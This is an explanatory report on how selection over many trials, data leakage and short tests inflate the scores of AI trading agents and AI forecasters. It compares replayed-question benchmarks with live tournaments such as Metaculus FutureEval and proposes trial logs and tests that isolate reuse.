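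In 19 of the 28 runs, the selected formulas had a combined Sharpe ratio of at least 2 in 2024–2025. An unskilled selection would reach 2 less than once in 300 attempts, so luck is very unlikely to explain the results. But these ratios leave out trading costs, which Gençay included, and the models may have learned about 2024–2025 during training. The task was also easier in one respect than timing trades in one share, because ranking thousands of shares every day gives many more chances to detect a weak pattern.

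Models with similar search scores had very different later results. The average Sharpe ratio of each run's 20 best formulas from 2022–2023 later fell from 3.93 to 3.24 for GPT-6.1-sol, and from 3.67 to 2.03 for muse-spark-1.3. Zhang and colleagues found that models with more varied ideas did better on the later data. Part of this link is automatic, since the selection rule favours formulas that differ from each other. But it shows a limit of judging a search by its trial count alone, because more varied trials raise the chance of a lucky result and also the chance of finding a real pattern.

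In one of these runs, the model accidentally applied a filter meant for the previous day's data to data from the same day, so all 210 of its candidates used future information. The benchmark's code check caught the error and removed the candidates.

### One look at the final data

Henry Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes a system that limits how often anyone can use the final test data. A language model proposes trading rules from a fixed vocabulary, and the system rejects near copies before they use up a trial. Each candidate must pass on a discovery period and then on a validation period. The system opens the final period only once per candidate, and it first makes a permanent record that it is about to do so. If the program crashes after making that record, the candidate doesn't get another chance.

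In its thirteenth run, the model produced a rule for selling options on a fund of large technology companies on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the discovery period and 3.34 in the validation period, then fell to 0.26 in the final period. The rule still made a small profit in the final period, but Zhang rejected it because it lost money in one half of that period.

The final period covered only six months and 72 trades, too little data to prove the rule was worthless. But the drop shows that a high validation score was not enough reason to trust the rule, especially since validation covered only 43 trades.

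A separate search through 232 simple rules shows how results from a single test period can be misleading. All four rules that passed the discovery period bought funds after a 20-day move, some after a rise and some after a fall. Both kinds passed because the funds had mostly gained value over the whole period, so nearly any rule for buying them would have looked good. Every rule that went on to validation failed.

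Zhang reports about two dozen sets of experiments, and two produced results that survived. The stronger result is that shares with a high proportion of trading away from public exchanges tend to earn less afterwards, and this held in every year from 2021 to 2026. The other is that shares that fall sharply when the whole market crashes tend to recover. Zhang had set out to test whether such moves continue, so this finding is less convincing than a prediction made in advance. With two dozen attempts, one success by luck would not be surprising.

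### What published papers disclose

In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026), the same author audited 91 papers on trading with language models, of which 75 included a trading test. The disclosures in those 75 were:

| Topic | What the papers did | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Trading costs | Deducted none | 38 |
| | Used a flat rate | 30 |
| | Estimated costs from data | 7 |
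| Model's knowledge cutoff | Known to be before the test | 24 |
| | Known not to be before the test | 22 |
| | Could not be determined | 29 |
| Number of trials | Not discussed | 39 |
| | Mentioned without a count | 6 |
| | Gave a count | 23 |
| | Adjusted the result for multiple trials | 7 |

In 13 of the 23 papers that report a number of trials, the number refers to repeated runs of a single version, usually three to five. Averaging these runs makes a score more reliable, but their number doesn't show how many other versions the developers tried. Only 17 of the 75 papers (23%) disclosed the size of their search or adjusted for it. Only five included trading costs, a control for leakage and a count of trials, even if repeated runs of one version qualify as a count.

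Of the 51 papers whose test might overlap with the model's training data, 50 had no control for leakage. Tests were also short, with a median length of 12 months. Thirteen papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. In a one-year test without costs, the best of about 25 unskilled strategies would average about that ratio.

Zhang fixed the list of papers and the coding rules before starting, and published a supporting quotation for each coding decision. Language models did the coding. When a second model recoded 18 papers, it agreed with the first on trial disclosure in 89% of cases. The papers come from one hand-picked collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang also sells the kind of research tools that would help with these problems.

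### A trial log for a forecaster

Gençay suggests that other AI agents that search for solutions should also record every evaluation and correct for the total, but has not tested this outside finance. For a forecasting scaffold, part of such a log might look like this invented example:

| Trial | Change | Questions scored | Brier score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting version | 200 | 0.151 | Keep |
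| 2 | Trial 1, plus an instruction to look up past frequencies | 200 | 0.148 | Keep |
| 3 | Trial 2, but averaging five forecasts | 120, then crashed | 0.139 | Fix and rerun |
| 4 | Trial 3 with the fault fixed | 200 | 0.146 | Keep |
| 5 | Trial 4 with a new search tool | 200 | 0.149 | Reject |

The crashed run belongs in the log because the developer saw its score and might have dropped the idea if the score had been poor. The rejected version belongs there too, since it could have won by luck. Each entry should also identify the exact prompt, language model, code, question set and stored search results, and who or what saw the score or the reasoning behind individual forecasts.

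The log should record every forecast as well as the average scores, because resampling tests and estimates of the effective number of trials need results for each question.

Even a careful log leaves out trials run before it began. Gençay counted the gold-trading system as a single trial because the log recorded only the finished version. Any earlier rules the trader tried and dropped while developing it would add to the true count. Similarly, a log of the run that produced Zhang's options rule would omit the twelve runs before it.

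Trials by other people are harder to count. A developer might copy a prompt that another team selected from hundreds of versions by testing them on the same public questions. The developer's log would show one trial, but the prompt's score would include all the luck from the other team's search. The hints in the August study had a similar problem, because ideas such as momentum became well known through decades of research on past share prices.

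The choice of test can also hide earlier trials. Zhang and colleagues picked their seven reports partly by how well earlier automated runs had done on them. The feedback given to those earlier runs included data from 2024, which was part of the final test period. This would not appear in the logs of the 28 new runs.

Zhang's log links each entry to the one before it with a cryptographic code, so anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. But the log cannot show a trial that someone ran on another computer.

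Missing trials matter most when the log is short. If a log lists 100 trials and the true number is 1,000, K rises from 2.53 to 3.26, or 29%. If it lists one trial and the true number is ten, K rises from zero to 1.57, so a developer who relies on the log makes no correction.

A developer can also estimate how many versions they would have to try for luck alone to explain the winner's lead. Suppose the winner beats the starting version by 0.010 in Brier score on 200 questions, where the noise that differs between versions is 0.0033. If the versions were independent and equally good, the developer would have to pick the best of about 470 to get a lead that large on average. If the log contains 40 trials, the developer can consider whether more than 400 unlogged trials could have influenced the choice. That might be implausible for one person editing prompts by hand, but not for a team that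 ran agents overnight before it started keeping a log.

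## AI forecasters scored on both past and live questions

A live test avoids the problem of missing trials, because nobody can choose a version by its score on events that haven't happened yet. Several AI forecasters tuned on past questions have also done well on live ones. But developers rarely enter the version they started with alongside the one they chose, so a good live result shows that the final system has skill, but not how much of it came from the tuning.

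### FutureSearch's replay benchmark

FutureSearch develops its forecaster on Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3), which held 1,907 resolved questions when the company described its method. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages that FutureSearch saved before the question resolved, and the search tool returns nothing from after the simulated date. Every new version of the forecaster answers the same questions using the same pages. A full pass costs about $2,000, which somewhat limits how many versions the company can test.

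FutureSearch's own system scored 0.1217 on a measure that pools Brier scores with a similar score for numeric forecasts. In a paired comparison, it led the best single-model agent, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, by 0.010, with a margin of error of 0.003.

Picking a version that was lucky on particular questions probably explains only a small part of that lead. In the earlier Brier example, which used the same margin of error, the best of 100 equally good versions gained about 0.003. Gaining 0.010 that way would take roughly a billion billion versions. But this calculation leaves out adaptive reuse and any luck shared by questions from the same months. FutureSearch also does not disclose how many versions it tried.

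FutureSearch also tested a scaffold change by running the same models and prompts in its own scaffold and in the agent software from each model's developer. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in its developer's software, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high effort and got worse by 0.007 at maximum effort. If FutureSearch had tested only GPT-5.5, it would have concluded that the developers' software was better for every model.

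The result for Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort is less certain (p = 0.04). FutureSearch reports five significance tests of this scaffold change, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.01, which only the GPT-5.5 result meets. The effect of a prompt may also depend on the model. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, christian and Wilson (2025) tentatively found that a prompt optimized for one model worked well on other models from the same company and worse on models from other companies.

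FutureSearch says its research on the benchmark confirmed that rankings on past questions track rankings on live ones, but its post gives no figures. Such agreement would mainly support comparisons between different language models, not between similar prompts for one model. FutureSearch warns that a team can overfit any benchmark it keeps testing on, and treats outside tournaments as the final test.

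### Whether first place lasted

Metaculus tests AI forecasters on live questions in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. FutureSearch's bot was first of 163 in the summer 2026 tournament when FutureSearch described its method. By mid-November, FutureSearch listed the bot as second of 284, with 5,783.66 points to the leader's 5,803.42. Metaculus (2026) had planned 300 to 500 questions for the season, so the gap was at most about 0.07 points per question. In the spring tournament, the average scores of the top ten bots had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, so the summer's top two bots were effectively tied.

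The bot also did well in MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 automatically generated questions each. In the 11 scored rounds that FutureSearch lists from June to October, its bot won three and finished in the top 6% every time, which luck cannot plausibly explain. Its worst rank, 17th of 407, came in the latest scored round, which also had the largest field.

The summer tournament and the replayed questions covered some of the same months, so the two tests were not fully independent. FutureSearch says BTF-3 poses its questions as of late April or May 2026, with outcomes over the following months. The tournament ran from 18 May into August. If tuning had given the bot a habit that suited those months, such as expecting little to change, it could have helped in both tests.

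The MiniBench rounds that began in September and October are better evidence that the bot's skill lasted. It finished 1st of 203, 5th of 234, 7th of 304 and 17th of 407. Four small rounds against a changing field are too few to establish that its skill declined. None of these results show how the versions FutureSearch rejected would have done.

### AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research each question separately, then a supervisor agent searches for facts to settle their disagreements. A formula then moves the probability away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. On 498 past questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

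Alur and colleagues compared many possible components of their forecasting system on ForecastBench questions, mostly on the same 498. They report scores for at least 19 variants, with different search methods, ways of combining forecasts, and final corrections. The score improved from 0.1230 without search to 0.1076 for the full system.

Under the assumptions of the earlier Brier example, the best of 19 independent and equally good variants would gain about 0.004 by luck on 498 questions, so most of the 0.015 improvement was probably real. But 0.004 is slightly more than the system's lead over the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues draw the safer conclusion that the system and the superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable.

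They avoided one chance to overfit. The final formula multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by a constant, and they took the constant √3 from earlier research instead of fitting it to their questions. They also report what fitting it would have done:

| Source of the constant | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1140 |
| Earlier research | 0.1076 |
| Fitted to the other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
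| Fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

A constant fitted to the same set improved the score by 0.0069, while one fitted to a different set improved it by only 0.0036. The two sets may have needed different corrections, so the smaller gain is not necessarily due to selection bias. But the result does show that a setting can help on new questions by only about half as much as it would on the questions used for development.

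The fairest comparison between past and live results uses prediction markets that Alur and colleagues selected by the same rules for both tests. On 322 resolved markets, with five forecast dates each, their system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. For the live test, they collected open markets from 15 to 21 August 2025 and scored the 64 that closed by 26 August. The system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111.

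The system scored 0.015 worse than the market on past questions and 0.011 better on live ones. Inflated past scores would tend to produce the opposite change. But even if the system differed from the market only as much as the two AI systems in the Brier example differ from each other, the margin of error on 64 markets would be about 0.016. The live test can rule out leakage of outcomes, but it is too small to measure the effect of the tuning, and it covers only markets that closed within days.

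### Forecasters trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program adjusts the model to favor the kinds of attempts that earn higher rewards. If the rewards depend on how questions resolved, the model can learn facts about the period the questions cover, as it can from other training on resolved questions.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepForecaster, a model with 35 billion parameters, using rewards that did not depend on outcomes. DeepForecaster regularly condenses its research into a "belief state", a summary of its current probabilities, the evidence, past searches and what to look up next. A second language model graded the searches and reasoning without seeing how the question resolved, so the grades could not directly teach DeepForecaster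 which events had happened.

Training in this stage used 680 questions and ended by 25 August 2026. The tests used live questions from 31 August onwards, so the gap could be as short as six days. Testing on later questions prevented DeepForecaster from training on their outcomes, but tests so soon after training do not show how the model would do once conditions had changed.

Chai and colleagues trained two versions with different algorithms, called PPO and GRPO. They tested both on ForecastBench, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and on FutureX, a benchmark with new questions every week. The FutureX column gives scores on its second level of difficulty, which uses multiple-choice questions:

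| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions (Brier score) | Polymarket, 126 questions (Brier score) | FutureX, about 53 questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.192 | 0.162 | 67.9 |
| PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 73.5 |

In their summary, Chai and colleagues highlight the PPO version's results on ForecastBench and Polymarket and the GRPO version's on FutureX. Users have to pick one version, and neither did best on every benchmark. The two differ by about three questions on FutureX. PPO's lead on ForecastBench is much larger, at 0.024 over the best general-purpose model, though many of those questions cover the same few weeks.

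Other developers have trained models on past questions and also entered them in live tests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on held-out Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without this training. It later ranked first on live sports questions in the Prophet Arena benchmark.

The company Mantic used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. Mantic's bot finished fourth of 173 in the spring 2026 tournament, but according to the Metaculus review, the company's live entries may not have used this model. The review doesn't report how long after the training period the developers tested either model.

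### Past and live scores side by side

| System | Past score | Live score | Versions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 0.1217 on 1,907 questions | Second of 284 bots in mid-November | Undisclosed |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1258 on 1,610 questions (market 0.1106) | 0.1002 on 64 questions (market 0.1111) | At least 19, total undisclosed |
| DeepForecaster (PPO) | Tested on live questions only | 0.151 on 229 questions | Seven in the published comparison, total undisclosed |
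| Foresight-32B | 0.179, number of questions not given | First on Prophet Arena's sports questions | Undisclosed |
| Mantic's trained model | 45.8, up from 38.6 | Fourth of 173, possibly with another model | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4.1 with an optimized prompt | 21.53, starting prompt 15.02, on 230 open questions scored against the crowd | 2.76, starting prompt 4.71, on about 350 questions | 100 prompts |

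In most rows, the past and live scores are not comparable because they use different questions or measures. Only the last row includes a count of trials and a live score for the starting version. There, the optimized prompt's lead over the starting version disappeared on live questions, and selection bias is only one possible cause.

A later result makes even that failure less clear. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots, most of which differed only in their language model. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt placed seventh among them, ahead of bots that used newer models. No GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt made the top 12. The intervals were wide, from 3.1 to 10.6 points for the optimized bot, so one season is not enough to judge a prompt.

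Some AI forecasters have done worse on new questions than their scores on past questions suggested. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Without a final adjustment to its probabilities, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check by Halawi on different questions did not reproduce the result. Overfitting is one possible cause, and leakage through the system's search tool is another.

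### Replay environments that renew their questions

Replay environments differ in what the forecaster can read and in how developers get new questions. *FutureSim* (2026) simulates the passage of time and lets agents read news articles published up to the simulated date, but not use the open web. Its questions concern events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. FABench, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, generates questions with a program that takes the forecast date as input, so anyone can rerun it with a later date to get new questions.

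FutureSearch also adds questions over time. BTF-3 grew from 1,907 to 2,386 questions, so at least a fifth of the larger set is new. The leaderboard pools old and new questions, but FutureSearch could measure part of the effect of reuse by scoring an old version of a forecaster and its successor separately on the new ones. Readers can't work this out from the published totals for the two sets, because FutureSearch also changed the scoring to count each numeric question three times as much as a yes-or-no question.

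Renewing the questions doesn't prevent overfitting if the developer tunes on each new set. But after development ends, a program like FABench's could generate questions for a later date that has already passed, which would be equivalent to a sealed set. This would avoid the months of waiting that a live test needs, though it would not rule out leakage.

### Limits of live tournaments

In a live tournament, a developer can still change a bot as results arrive. Metaculus allows this, and in its summer announcement it invited newcomers to enter an early version and improve it during the season. These changes don't inflate the total score, because each forecast comes before its outcome. But the total reflects the performance of a series of versions, as in walk-forward testing, and the last version may be better or worse than the total suggests. Metaculus leaves its own bots unchanged all season,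 so they give a steadier comparison.

Teams can also enter several bots and draw attention to the best one. Two of the top ten in spring 2026 were called Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, which suggests a shared developer. ForecastBench accepts up to three submissions from one email address, but developers can also run other versions on their own. Chai and colleagues submitted two versions, ran others before the deadline, and scored those once the outcomes were public. None of these forecasts could have used the answers, but developers who work this way can run any number of versions and report only the best.

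Luck also tends to inflate the top score more when there are more entries. FutureSearch lists 506 entries on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard. If all of them were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about three standard errors above its true level.

Most tournaments have too few questions to rank the best bots reliably. The average scores of the spring top ten ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points, a spread of 5.7. If ten equally good bots had independent errors as large as Metaculus reports, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 6.7 points. This comparison is rough, because these ten had already outscored 163 others, but their order could easily be luck.

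Scores on FutureX can move a lot from week to week. In Chai and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 answered 95% of the easiest questions correctly in the first week, 74% in the second and 50% in the third. Each week had fewer than 20 of these questions.

Questions in the same tournament can also have related outcomes, so a forecaster who is lucky on one may be lucky on several. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight, although the top ten bots in spring 2026 would have been the same without this adjustment. The adjustment cannot correct for a whole season that happened to suit one kind of forecaster.

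Choosing the best season adds further selection. FutureSearch's post mentioned a MiniBench win, but its full list shows 3 wins in 11 rounds, which is a much better basis for predicting the next round. Developers can also use fast tournaments to improve their bots. In a fall 2025 survey of bot makers, 54% said MiniBench was valuable for this.

Metaculus avoids some of this selection bias when it compares bots with people. It picks the ten best bots on one part of the season's questions, then scores them as a team on other questions that professional forecasters also answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Bots chosen for their live scores therefore seem to do well on new questions too, at least within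 the same season.

ForecastBench scores need particular care because forecasters can see the market price on many of its questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in how AI compares with them. But *The Copier Line* raises a similar concern and finds that 442 of 527 ForecastBench forecasters scored worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

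These criticisms don't directly contradict the conclusion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, since both AI systems and superforecasters can use market prices. They matter more for testing whether gains on past questions persist on live ones. Two versions of a system that both copy the market will get almost the same score on both kinds of question, so a close match between the scores is weak evidence about whether the developer's other changes helped.

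Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. *The Copier Line* found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the benchmark's scale had changed, while their underlying score stayed the same. A developer who compared an old index with a new one could mistake the drop for a real decline.

### A test that would isolate reuse

To measure how much of a gain comes from reuse, a developer could freeze the starting version and the winner, including their language models, and score both in four ways. The Brier scores in this example are invented:

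| Test | Starting version | Winner | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed questions used to choose the winner | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| Unused replayed questions from the same months | 0.151 | 0.144 | 0.007 |
| Later questions, replayed after they resolve | 0.156 | 0.152 | 0.004 |
| The same later questions, answered live | 0.158 | 0.155 | 0.003 |

The first three rows use the three-set design suggested earlier for prompts. The first drop, of 0.003, measures luck on particular questions, and the second reflects real change in the world or a forecasting habit that suited the earlier months.

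The last drop, of 0.001, is between replayed and live forecasts by the same versions on the same questions, so selection and changes in the world cannot explain it. Apart from random variation between runs, it must come from the replay, through leaked information or differences in which web pages the forecaster could find. The remaining lead of 0.003 is the part of the gain that carried over to live use.

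Measuring these drops takes many questions. Given the paired differences from the Brier example, detecting a 0.005 change in the lead between two separate question sets would take about 2,650 independent questions per set. The main Metaculus tournament runs three times a year with 300 to 500 questions each time, so it would take two to three years to fill one set. Comparing replayed and live forecasts could take fewer questions because it uses each one twice.

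A developer with a complete log of trials could also check whether the inflation grows with the size of the search by drawing random groups of 5, 20 and 100 versions from the log. They would pick the version in each group that scored best on the reused questions, then score it on the unused ones. For equally good versions and about 1,800 questions, the formula for the best of N predicts an average drop of 0.0013 for groups of 5 and 0.0027 for groups of 100. If the drop grew by more than this between the two group sizes, it would suggest that later versions had built on the luck of earlier ones.
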